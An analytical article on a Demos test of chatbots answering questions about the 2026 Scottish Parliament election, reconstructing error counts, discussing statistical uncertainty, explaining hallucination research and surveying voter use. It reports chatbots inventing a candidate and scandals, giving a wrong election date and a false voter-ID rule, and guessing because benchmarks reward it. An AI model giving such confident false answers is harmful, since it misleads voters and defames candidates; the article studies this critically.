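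These rates apply to a single question, and people often ask more than one. If each response were independent of the last, someone who asked three questions like those in the test would have an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty response from ChatGPT, about 52% from Gemini and 25% from Grok, the best service in the test. All three figures would be lower with easier questions.

### The counts behind the percentages

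An error rate is a whole number divided by another whole number, so a precise percentage limits what the two numbers can be. Grok's rate is the most useful because Chambers gives it to two decimal places. Of all the possible totals below 100, only 78 responses can produce 8.97%. The other three rates also fit 78:

44 ÷ 78 = 56.4%

36 ÷ 78 = 46.2%

17 ÷ 78 = 21.8%

7 ÷ 78 = 8.97%

For the combined results, 320 is the only total between four full sets of 78 responses (312) and five (390) that fits every published share. On that total, 178 responses were entirely accurate (55.6%), 81 were partly accurate (25.3%) and 28 were entirely inaccurate (8.75%). The partly and entirely inaccurate responses together make 109 with errors (34.1%).

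That leaves eight responses for AI Overviews. Demos reported that AI Overviews answered only 11% of the prompts, which is a useful check because the calculation above doesn't use that figure. Eight answers to 75 prompts is 10.7%, which rounds to 11%, but eight answers to 78 prompts would be 10.3%, which rounds to 10%. So the figure for AI Overviews fits 75 prompts, while the other services' error rates fit 78 responses. Perhaps Demos put a few prompts to the chatbots more than once, or counted some follow-up replies separately. Three extra responses per service would make little difference to the results.

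The four chatbots account for 104 of the 109 responses with errors, so the other five must have come from AI Overviews. Google displayed eight summaries for the 75 prompts, so AI Overviews would rank worst of the five services as a share of summaries displayed (62.5%) but best as a share of prompts (6.7%). The higher figure is more relevant to someone reading a summary, and the lower one to someone about to type a question into Google. Eight summaries are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

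The combined rate of 34.1% includes these eight. Leaving out AI Overviews would lower it to 104 out of 312, or 33.3%. No whole number of entirely accurate responses out of 312 comes to 55.6%, which indicates that AI Overviews was included.

### Misreadings of the one-third figure

Of the 320 responses, 33 (about 10%) were neither accurate nor wrong. They were probably non-answers, but they cannot be the searches for which Google displayed no summary, because there were about 67 of those.

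*AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* counts refusals as errors in its figure of 44.4% "at least partially wrong", although a chatbot that declines to answer has not told the voter anything false. The figure could instead serve as the share of responses that failed to give a voter a fully correct answer, since a refusal does not help someone who wants to know where to vote.

| What the share counts | Calculation | Result |
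|---|---|---|
| Responses with an error, out of all responses | 109 ÷ 320 | 34.1% |
| The same, leaving out AI Overviews | 104 ÷ 312 | 33.3% |
| The same, leaving out the non-answers | 109 ÷ 287 | 38.0% |
| Everything not entirely accurate | 142 ÷ 320 | 44.4% |

Errors appeared in 46.2% of ChatGPT's responses, 12 percentage points above the combined rate of 34.1%. The blog post makes ChatGPT look roughly average by comparing its 46.2% with a combined figure of 44.4%, which counts more than just responses with errors.

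The third row of the table, 38%, is the error rate among responses that attempted an answer. It is a reasonable alternative to 34.1%. A service can lower its error rate by refusing to answer, as Gemini did in 2024, so the ranking may partly reflect refusals. At least 30 of the 33 non-answers must have come from the four chatbots, but the published rates do not show how many came from each.

Even if all 33 non-answers were Grok's, it would have got seven of 45 attempted answers wrong, an error rate of 15.6%, still lower than Gemini's. If all 33 were Gemini's, its rate would rise to 37.8%, still lower than ChatGPT's. So non-answers cannot explain why Grok came first or Gemini second. The order of the bottom two is less certain. If just 15 of the non-answers were ChatGPT's and none were Replika's, ChatGPT would have a higher error rate than Replika on the questions each tried to answer.

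Local Government Lawyer correctly gives 34.1% as a share of responses "across chatbots", but calls them responses "about elections", when all of them concerned one election and three of its constituencies. Lepper reports the one-third figure under a headline about a different result, from a poll in which 30% of voters said they had seen AI-generated content about a politician or candidate. Neither the 34.1% nor the 30% means that a third of voters got false information from a chatbot.

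Chambers repeatedly uses the word "disinformation", which normally means false information spread on purpose. "Misinformation" is the better word, because nothing in the published results suggests that OpenAI, Google, xAI or Replika's maker intended any of these errors.

### How firm the differences between services are

The ranges in the first table come from the Wilson formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample:

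(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of responses with an error and *n* is the number of responses. For a 95% range, *z* is 1.96. If Demos drew many random sets of 78 questions and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the service's true error rate.

The ranges for Replika and ChatGPT overlap heavily, while Gemini's (14 to 32%) and Grok's (4 to 17%) overlap only slightly. If these ranges are accurate, a gap as large as the one between Gemini and Grok would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

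But the ranges are too narrow if Demos asked the same 26 questions about each of the three constituencies, because a mistake that a chatbot repeats is not a separate piece of evidence each time. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

In this formula, *m* is the number of times each question appears, here three, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results for the same question are. If they are no more alike than results for different questions, *ρ* is 0 and the sample is worth 78 responses. If they always match, *ρ* is 1 and the sample is worth only 26.

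In that extreme case, ChatGPT's range would widen to 29–65%, Gemini's to 10–41% and Grok's to 3–26%. Chance could then easily explain the gap between Gemini and Grok, but not the larger gap between ChatGPT and Grok.

The true value of *ρ* is probably somewhere in between. The answer about voter ID is the same in every constituency, but the candidates differ, so a chatbot could list them correctly for one constituency and incorrectly for another. It seems safe to say that Grok made fewer errors than ChatGPT or Replika on these questions that day. It is much less certain that Grok also did better than Gemini.

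### Errors that could cost someone a vote

The error rate counts every faulty response equally, whether the mistake is about polling day or a candidate's views. The most serious mistakes for voters are those that could stop them from voting, and the chatbots made several in the test.

ChatGPT gave an election date that was wrong by more than two months, according to Lepper, who does not say whether it was too early or too late. The election was on 7 May, so a date that was too early would have fallen before 7 March. It would already have passed when Demos asked, and most people would notice that. A date that was too late would have fallen in July or afterwards, and anyone who relied on it would have missed both the registration deadline of 20 April and polling day.

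Even so, people have a fair chance of noticing an error this large. Leaflets, posters and news reports appear in the weeks before an election, and registered voters get a poll card with the date on it. A date wrong by one day might well do more harm, because it would not look odd. People who had not yet registered were most at risk from ChatGPT's mistake, because they would get no poll card and had to register more than two weeks before polling day.

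At least one response contained the false claim that voters need ID for Scottish Parliament elections. Neither Lepper nor Chambers names the service that produced it. Most people who believed the claim would have brought a passport or driving licence unnecessarily, but those without suitable ID might have stayed at home, where polling staff could not correct the mistake.

The error about voter ID is harder to notice than the wrong date, because voters do have to show ID at UK general elections. Someone who had shown ID at the July 2024 general election would have had little reason to doubt that the same rule applied to the Scottish Parliament election.

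Demos also recorded errors about who was eligible to vote. A chatbot that applied the House of Commons rules would mostly err by excluding eligible voters, such as 16-year-olds and many foreign nationals. Many of them would have been voting for the first time, with no earlier experience to make them doubt a confident wrong answer.

### False statements about candidates

Replika invented a candidate. This is probably the test's best-known result, but it may be one of the less harmful errors, because a voter who liked the invented candidate would see that the name wasn't on the ballot paper. It would be late to start comparing the real candidates by then, but the voter could still choose one.

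Other responses placed a real candidate in the wrong constituency. This error is harder to detect, because someone who looks up the name will find a real person with a real campaign. The new boundaries made it harder still, because many voters were unsure which constituency they lived in.

The invented scandals are more troubling. Replika made up an accusation of nepotism against one candidate. In another response, a chatbot described an expenses scandal that never happened. Lepper's wording suggests, but does not confirm, that this was also Replika.

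A false scandal is much harder to check than a false election date. Voters can look up the date on an official page, but there is no equivalent page for ruling out a scandal. A voter who searches for the story and finds nothing may conclude that it is false or that the newspapers missed it. Unlike a mistake about polling hours, a false accusation also harms the candidate it names.

Chambers argues that such errors are more dangerous than false posts on social media because only one person sees each answer. Fact-checkers can find a misleading post and reply to it, but a candidate will probably never hear of an accusation that a chatbot made in a private conversation, and so cannot rebut it.

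This argument is good on correction but weaker on the scale of the harm. Chambers's own example of older methods, an edited campaign advert from a 2025 by-election, reached an estimated half a million people on Facebook and Instagram, while one response from Replika reaches one person. To do comparable damage, the chatbot would have to repeat the same accusation to many people, and the test ran each question only once, which is not enough to show whether it would. If it invented a different scandal each time, many candidates would suffer a little, and no single story would spread. If it told the same story to everybody who asked about a particular candidate, the effect would be closer to the advert's, but nobody could see it from outside.

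Gemini gave the wrong position for a candidate on the Scottish Assisted Dying Bill, a proposal to let terminally ill adults get help to end their lives. Voters couldn't rely on the party's manifesto to spot this mistake, as they could on many other subjects, because parties usually leave assisted dying to each member's conscience, and candidates from the same party can disagree. Such a mistake could change the vote of someone who cares strongly about the issue.

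Another response described a fraud investigation involving the SNP as still under way, and linked it to people the authorities had already cleared. Neither Chambers nor Lepper names the service. Unlike the expenses story, the investigation was real, and older news reports would have described it as continuing. The outdated response did the same kind of harm as a made-up scandal, because it presented cleared people as still under suspicion. It could also have influenced voters in all 73 constituencies, since the SNP stood in every one.

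Lepper and Chambers do not count the errors by type, so readers can't tell whether one response or several contained the wrong date. Neither of them connects any of the examples to Grok or AI Overviews. Grok's seven faulty responses may have contained small slips or may have included the false rule about ID. A service with few errors could still do more harm than one with many if its errors were about how to vote.

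Of the 109 faulty responses, 81 also contained correct information. These are in some ways worse than responses that were wrong throughout, which give the reader more chances to notice an error. Someone who recognises the correct date and polling hours has some reason to trust the next sentence, which may be a false statement about ID.

### Missing, broken and outdated links

A voter could catch many of these mistakes by following a link to an official page. But Demos found that nearly half of the responses gave no official source or link, and some of the links were broken.

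How much a missing link matters depends on the question. A reader could have checked the date, the ID rule and the voting age on the Electoral Commission's website in a minute or two. A link would have helped less with the assisted dying question, where the best source might be a candidate's website or the record of a vote in the Parliament. It would not have helped with the invented scandals, though its absence might have made a reader suspicious.

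Old sources were a particular problem for ChatGPT, with 44% of those it cited at least a year old (a figure unrelated to the 44.4% in the blog post). An old page could still give the right answer on voter ID, which Scottish Parliament elections required in neither 2021 nor 2026. But a page written before late March 2025 predated the order that set the new constituency boundaries and could not have reported which MSPs decided to stand down in the final year before the election, so it was nearly useless for questions about who was standing and where.

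A date on the citation would at least let the reader judge whether the source is current. Having to open the page to find the date defeats much of the purpose of asking a chatbot.

Grok had the lowest error rate of the four chatbots, and a voter who accepted its answers without checking them would have been right about nine times out of ten. But its links were often irrelevant or of poor quality, so a voter who checked a correct answer might have rejected it after finding a page on another subject or a source they had no reason to trust.

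The quality of a service's links was a poor guide to its accuracy in this test. This weakens the usual advice to check a chatbot's sources, which works only if the sources are relevant and current. A voter who wanted the election date or the ID rules would have done better to ignore the links and go straight to the Electoral Commission.

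## Why the chatbots made these errors

Demos could read the chatbots' answers but not see how the software produced them, so any explanation of a single error is an inference from research on similar models. Errors appeared in 34.1% of all responses from the five services combined, and they probably had several causes. Even a single error can have more than one possible explanation. For example, a chatbot might have claimed that Scottish voters need ID because its training text mostly covers UK general elections, or because it searched the web and found advice meant for England.

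### Outdated facts and the false ID rule

A chatbot that does not search the web cannot report anything newer than its training cutoff. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says Claude won't automatically know about candidate announcements. Failure to search is a likely reason some responses put real candidates in the wrong constituency, since most writing about Scottish seats before October 2025 used the old map. It could also explain the outdated response about the SNP fraud investigation. A later cutoff might not have fixed that error, because reports of a live investigation probably far outnumber reports of its end.

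ChatGPT's wrong election date is harder to explain. By law, Scottish Parliament elections are normally held on the first Thursday in May, so the date was known well in advance. Confusion with the last UK general election would not explain the error either, because that election was on 4 July, slightly less than two months after the Scottish date of 7 May, and ChatGPT's date was wrong by more than two months. The date may have been a guess.

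There is a better candidate for the ID error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, showed that a common fact can crowd out a rarer, related one even when all the training text is true. One model, asked for a famous singer in North Korea, named Kim Jong Un, because the country's name outweighed the word "singer". To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one kind of statement outnumbered a similar kind by anything from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. The relative error rate followed a simple law:

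R = α log(*P* ÷ *P*₀)

Here *P* is how many times more often the common statement appears than the rare one, and α and *P*₀ are constants. R is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the question it correctly answers. Each tenfold increase in *P* adds the same amount to R.

The effect was also stronger when the distinguishing words made up a smaller share of the rare question. "Do I need photo ID to vote in the Scottish Parliament election?" has 12 words, and only "Scottish" separates it from the same question about the UK Parliament. There is plenty of news coverage and official advice about ID at UK general elections, but little to write about a rule that voters don't need ID at Scottish Parliament elections. Zhang and colleagues did not test election rules, and their models had at most 13 billion parameters, probably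 far fewer than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. However, they found that larger models were more prone to the problem.

### Invented candidates and scandals

In the passage that Local Government Lawyer quotes, the Demos report uses "hallucinating" only for the candidate who did not exist. The best-known account of such errors is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. The paper argues that such inventions begin as ordinary statistical errors in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

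Their argument compares two tasks. One is to write a true statement, and the other is to sort true statements from plausible false ones. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect have ruled out the false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact version subtracts two small terms. The first is small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match how often statements of that kind occur in the training text.

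Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, which is why models seldom misspell words, but it is very hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For such facts, the researchers show that a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate at a rate of at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

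A model can't work out a local candidate's name from the party or the place, just as it can't work out a person's birthday. A party leader's name is on countless pages, but a small party's candidate in one constituency may appear in a single local news story, or in none before the training cutoff. The model has still learned very well what an answer looks like, with a party followed by a first name and a surname. A plausible invented name is therefore a likely continuation, which is probably how Replika came to invent a candidate.

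The chatbots may have invented scandals partly because the question, as Robinson paraphrases it, assumes there was a scandal. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German questions that presupposed something false about a politician, and put each to three models three times. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented its co-leader Tino Chrupalla for holding a language course at the conference of the rival CDU. Meta's Llama-3-8B replied that it did, and added that some members had criticised him.

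OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the false premise 84% of the time and accepted it 10% of the time. Llama accepted it half the time, and the small model Mistral-7B accepted it 92% of the time. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the services Demos tested. But the researchers had chosen premises that people would reject at once. An expenses scandal is far more believable, and a model has no stored fact that contradicts it. The model would have to treat the absence of any report as a reason to doubt the question.

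### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

The guessing persists even though developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

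Suppose a model has a probability *p* of naming the right candidate and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Its expected score from answering is:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

"I don't know" scores zero. If wrong answers cost nothing, any guess with some chance of being right beats it.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 point | Wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
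| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a one-point penalty, guessing pays only above 50% confidence, and with a three-point penalty only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests adopt penalties like these and state the threshold in the instructions. (For a 75% threshold they print a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

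The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, depends on whether errors are penalized. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but with a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

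This convincingly explains why a model would name a candidate it has no information about, but it explains the other errors less well. A model trained on thousands of pages about UK voter ID may assign a 95% probability to Scottish voters needing it, and would answer under any penalty in the table. Scoring also cannot explain why errors appeared in 46.2% of ChatGPT's responses and only 8.97% of Grok's, since OpenAI and xAI compete on much the same tests.

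The incentive to guess probably aggravates errors more than it causes them. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise describes grading as amplifying errors that already arise from flawed data and the models' limits. Kalai and colleagues concede that their theory does not account for the size of an error, so a slightly wrong name counts the same as an invented scandal. They do not think hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. But they do not expect web search to remove the problem, since the tests still reward a guess when a search finds nothing.

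### One question, with and without a search

If a voter in Shetland asked a chatbot on 27 March, "Who is standing in my constituency?", the question would not include a place, so the chatbot would first have to ask for one or use whatever location the app supplied.

Without a search, the model writes its list from its training text. That text is likely to feature the 2021 candidates and the sitting MSP prominently, whether or not the MSP is standing again. If a party had no local coverage before the training cutoff, the model can only leave a gap or produce a plausible name. Shetland had seven declared candidates that day. Even if the model had an independent 80% chance of getting each name right, it would get all seven right only 21% of the time.

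Web search adds steps, and each can fail. First, the model has to run a search. When Anthropic gave two Claude models more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, the models searched for 92% and 95% of the prompts and answered the rest from memory. Demos did not test Claude, and the equivalent rates for the five services it tested are unknown. ChatGPT's old citations suggest that it searched for some of the questions, though a model can also produce links from memory, which might explain some of the broken ones.

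Next, the model has to word the query. "Shetland election candidates" could bring up pages about the council or the 2021 election. Including "Scottish Parliament" and "2026" would get better results, but there was no official list until the following week, so the search would have returned party announcements, local news and other pages that mentioned the contest.

*ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (The Next Web, 2026) describes "data voids", subjects with so little original reporting that propaganda fills the search results. For a Scottish constituency, an old candidate page or an automatically written summary seems more likely to fill the gap. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), which examined American guides for The Washington Post, often traced errors to websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. For UK politics,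 the analytics company Peec found that AI models cited Facebook more than any other source, according to Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders*.

Finally, the model has to report the page correctly. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of answers drawn from supplied documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, although the right text was available. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool for questions about a user's own documents. Common Weal's *Chatbots Vs Democracy* gives a Scottish example, in which an AI search engine was asked whether a party supported a certain policy and answered yes on the basis of another party's manifesto. Gemini's mistake about a candidate's position on assisted dying could have come from a similar mix-up, or from a guess with no source.

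### How much web search helps

Search removes many errors. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four models on 783 questions about fixed facts from before their training cutoffs, first with search off and then with it on. A second set has 288 questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff, such as who currently runs a company. Kale ran these with search on in August 2026 for a revised version of the paper. The last column of the table shows the results for the same questions when an external Google search replaced each model's built-in search.

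| Correct answers | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, external search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

Search eliminated between half and two-thirds of the errors on the fixed facts. On the changed facts, which are closer to an election question, roughly three answers in ten were still wrong with the built-in search, or four in ten for Haiku. The last column shows that the correct information was available on the web. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded queries and poor choice of sources, and found that a second search seldom made up for a bad first one. The models also became overconfident once they could search, so a voter could not take a confident tone as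 a sign that the search had worked.

Kale allowed only two searches per question, and a consumer app may run more. But Kale also chose easy questions, whose answers should appear in the first or second result of an ordinary search. Information about little-known candidates is often harder to find.

Misreading a page was a minor problem in Kale's test, where the answers were about two words long, but it matters more in long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and required a citation for each factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. The cited source was often real and relevant but did not support the details. Errors also became more common later in a conversation because the model built on its earlier mistakes, so answers to a voter's follow-up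 questions may be less reliable than the first answer. The tasks were deliberately hard, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for election questions. GPT-5 with search reached 95% accuracy on the short questions in SimpleQA.

The models have improved since then, but they still struggle with difficult searches. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), an October test of questions that take many searches, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 68.8 out of 100. Grok 4.20 returned the most links, about 14 per run, but its answers were not the best. Demos had also received many links from Grok, including many irrelevant ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that search helped weaker models more than stronger ones at spotting and correcting false statements, but weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. The underlying model therefore matters as well as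 the search, and either could explain the gap between ChatGPT and Grok in March.

OpenAI complained that Demos had used an outdated version of ChatGPT. This complaint is hard to assess, but a newer version would probably not have solved the problem. GPT-5.3 Instant, which became ChatGPT's standard model in March 2026, reduced hallucinations by up to 26.8% with web search, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*. If Demos tested the older model and the full reduction applied to its questions, the newer model would have lowered ChatGPT's error rate from 46.2% to about 34%.

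Chatbots can answer much better once a good page on the subject exists. From February 2026, Full Fact asked several models about false claims just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one corrected itself, and some answers cited the new article. But some models still made errors after a fact-check was published. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor. One Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor, then added a false story about the King with links to fake news pages. There would usually be no fact-check for a chatbot to find about a scandal it had invented.

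### What a service gains and loses by declining

Google's AI Overviews made few errors mainly because they answered only 11% of Demos's prompts. Demos could not tell whether Google was deliberately limiting answers about elections or whether its ordinary rules for showing a summary had the same effect.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If the counts inferred from the published percentages are right, AI Overviews gave about four correct and seven faulty summaries per 100 prompts. ChatGPT, assuming it attempted every question, gave 54 correct and 46 faulty answers. AI Overviews then does better than ChatGPT if a faulty answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For it to do better than Grok, which gave 91 correct and nine faulty answers on the same assumption, the harm would have to be more than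 30 times as great as the good. A service as unreliable as ChatGPT was that day could reasonably decline many election questions, but if Grok had refused them all, users would have missed many correct answers.

The harm from declining to answer also varies by question. Someone who asks about voter ID and gets a link to the Electoral Commission can read the correct rule there within a few seconds. Someone who asks about local candidates before nominations close has no official list to consult, so a refusal does more harm. It does less harm in AI Overviews, because people who get no summary still see the ordinary search results.

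Companies can avoid some of this trade-off by putting official data into the answer itself. In October 2026, OpenAI added election data to ChatGPT for American voters. The data covers registration, deadlines and voting locations, and its supplier monitors changes throughout the election period. But Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships did not prevent significant errors about races and candidates.

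## How many voters asked chatbots, and whether the errors reached them

Demos tested chatbots but did not study voters. A wrong answer does harm only if someone asks the question, believes the reply and acts on it. Two surveys in the last days of the campaign, one across the UK and one in Scotland, measured how many people asked chatbots questions. There is less evidence on how chatbots' answers affect people, and it comes from experiments unrelated to the Scottish election.

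### Use in the week before polling day

The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults aged 18 and over online for Demos between 30 April and 6 May, and weighted the results to be representative of the population (*AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026). Local Government Lawyer reported that 20% had used a chatbot or an AI search service for information about the May elections, which Demos equated to more than 10 million adults.

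With a sample of that size, the 20% has a margin of error of a little under two percentage points. The question's wording adds more uncertainty, because "AI search service" could include Google's AI Overviews. These appear whether or not people want them, and some people who read one may not have thought of it as AI. People are often unsure whether they have seen AI content, and in the same survey 39% did not know whether they had seen a political deepfake (Cooke, 2026). An online survey also misses people who rarely use the internet, which probably pushes the figure up. But much of England had no election on 7 May, so use may have been higher among people who had a vote.

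Opinium interviewed extra people to bring its Scottish and Welsh samples up to 1,000 each. An ordinary UK sample of 2,005 would include about 170 Scots, and a result of 20% among them would have a margin of error of six points, compared with about two and a half for a sample of 1,000. Opinium published separate tables for Scotland. The 20% figure for AI use covers the whole UK, so it doesn't give the share of Scottish voters who used AI. The survey also left out 16- and 17-year-olds, who could vote in Scotland.

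The best published evidence for Scotland is a survey that University of Strathclyde researchers ran with the polling company Survation in the week before the election. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents never used AI chatbots for election-related purposes. At most 29% had done so, and that figure may include people who answered "don't know".

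Almost 90% of people over 65 never used chatbots for the election, while 25% of those aged 25 to 34 and 16% of those aged 16 to 24 used AI tools for election information often or very often. About one respondent in ten had used a chatbot to research party policies, to learn about candidates or leaders, or to check a political claim. Demos found some of the worst errors on these kinds of questions.

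Seven per cent of respondents had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, as had 13% of those aged 16 to 24. The University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI* calls the younger group voters, but the survey took place before polling day and some of them presumably did not vote. Luxton and colleagues do not give the sample size. If it was about 1,000, the youngest group would have had perhaps 100 to 130 people, and the 13% figure could easily be six points too high or too low.

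### Why 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2026 are not a trend

The 20% is higher than an earlier figure from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, but the two may not be directly comparable. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reported that up to 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for political information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. If the figures were comparable, they would suggest that use rose by about half in under two years.

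The 13% comes from a survey of 2,499 people in the four days after the election of 4 July 2024. Of these, 1,024 (about 41%) were chatbot users, and 32% of those users said they had asked about politics, which is 13% of everyone surveyed. But the question was about "UK current affairs or political issues", with the election mentioned only in brackets as an example, so someone who had asked ChatGPT only about the war in Ukraine could truthfully have said yes. The question also covered the previous four weeks, although the paper's summary refers to the week before the election.

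Opinium asked only about the May elections, a narrower subject than in the 2024 question, which would make the 2026 figure lower than if the 2024 question had been repeated. It also included AI search, which would make the figure higher. We can't tell from the two percentages which difference mattered more. The 2024 survey also covered people eligible to vote in a general election, while Opinium's covered all adults, including many with no election that week.

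The wording of the question affected the result in the 2024 survey. When the researchers gave people a list of sources and asked which they had used to find out about politics or current affairs, only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Another reasonable question, put to the same people about the same four weeks, gave a figure of 13% for chatbots.

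A survey from the London School of Economics offers a better comparison, because it repeated the question about sources. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) found that 20.3% of 2,137 UK adults used chatbots for political information, up from 9% in 2024. Use has very probably grown, but the size of the increase is less certain. The researchers matched their sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by how keen people were on technology, and 93.1% of the sample had used a chatbot at some point and 35.7% used one every day. They also acknowledge that the sample differs from the 2024 one.

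That may also explain why Yousefi and colleagues found no significant difference in political use between age groups, while the Strathclyde survey found a very large one. If nearly everyone in a sample has used a chatbot, its older members are not typical of older people.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | Eligible UK voters | Chatbots as a source on politics or current affairs | 9% |
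| The same survey | Eligible UK voters | Asking a chatbot about politics or current affairs | 13% |
| Yousefi and colleagues, 2026 | UK adults | Chatbots as a source of political information | 20.3% |
| Opinium, 30 April to 6 May 2026 | UK adults | Chatbot or AI search for information on the May elections | 20% |
| Luxton and colleagues, week before 7 May 2026 | People in Scotland | Any election-related use of chatbots | at most 29% |

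### Low trust among the public, high trust among users

In the Opinium survey, 47% of respondents were worried about chatbots giving inaccurate information about elections and candidates. 49% did not trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media. In Scotland, 13% of respondents thought AI-generated political information was very or completely accurate, and 40% thought it was biased.

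Distrust on this scale doesn't necessarily protect voters from the errors. These percentages include people who never ask a chatbot about politics, perhaps because they don't trust it, and those who do ask have a much better opinion of the answers. In the 2024 survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information thought the replies were accurate, and 89% found them useful. Yousefi and colleagues also found that people mostly judged political information from AI to be accurate, though they were more wary of help with choosing how to vote.

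High satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who doesn't know that a chatbot gave them the wrong voting rule will rate the answer highly. But it suggests that many users would have accepted a wrong answer that a chatbot gave in the Demos test.

Belief that AI is biased was highest among Scots aged 16 to 24 (48%) and 25 to 34 (47%), the age groups that used it most. Luxton and colleagues suggest that young people may have learned its limits by using it. But the sceptics and the users in each age group may be different people, and averages by age can't show whether they are. People in a hurry are unlikely to check an AI's answer against an official page, and among those who used AI for political information, 44% did so because it was faster than other sources and 36% because it was easier.

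### What people learn from a chatbot and from a web search

Voters who don't ask a chatbot may find equally wrong information elsewhere, so a fair test must compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Luettgau and colleagues did this with 1,147 UK residents, randomly assigning 584 to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to an ordinary search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. The other two served as a control. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research.

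Both groups became slightly better informed. In the chatbot group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. In the search group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much looking things up improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The average gain was 0.26 on the model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

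The paper's title claims that chatbots work "as effectively" as search, which is a bit stronger than the result supports. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 either way as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole range of differences consistent with the data would have had to fit inside that band, but the range is more than twice as wide as the band. Chatbots could still have been worse by 0.09, about a third of the average gain. The experiment is fairly good evidence that chatbots did not leave people much worse informed than search did.

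The answer key also wrongly marks as true the statement that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. They provide roughly half of the country's electricity, but a much smaller share of its energy, which also includes petrol and gas for heating. A participant who learned the difference would have looked less well informed. Both groups rated the same statements, so this probably did little to favour either one.

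The experiment's choice of subjects is a more serious limitation for the Scottish election. Thousands of reports cover immigration and climate change, so a model can answer questions about them well from its training text. The Demos test included questions about local candidates, who get far less coverage, and about voting rules that differ between Scottish Parliament and UK Parliament elections. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for national policy debates, but the experiment gives little reassurance that chatbots can accurately tell a voter in Shetland who is standing.

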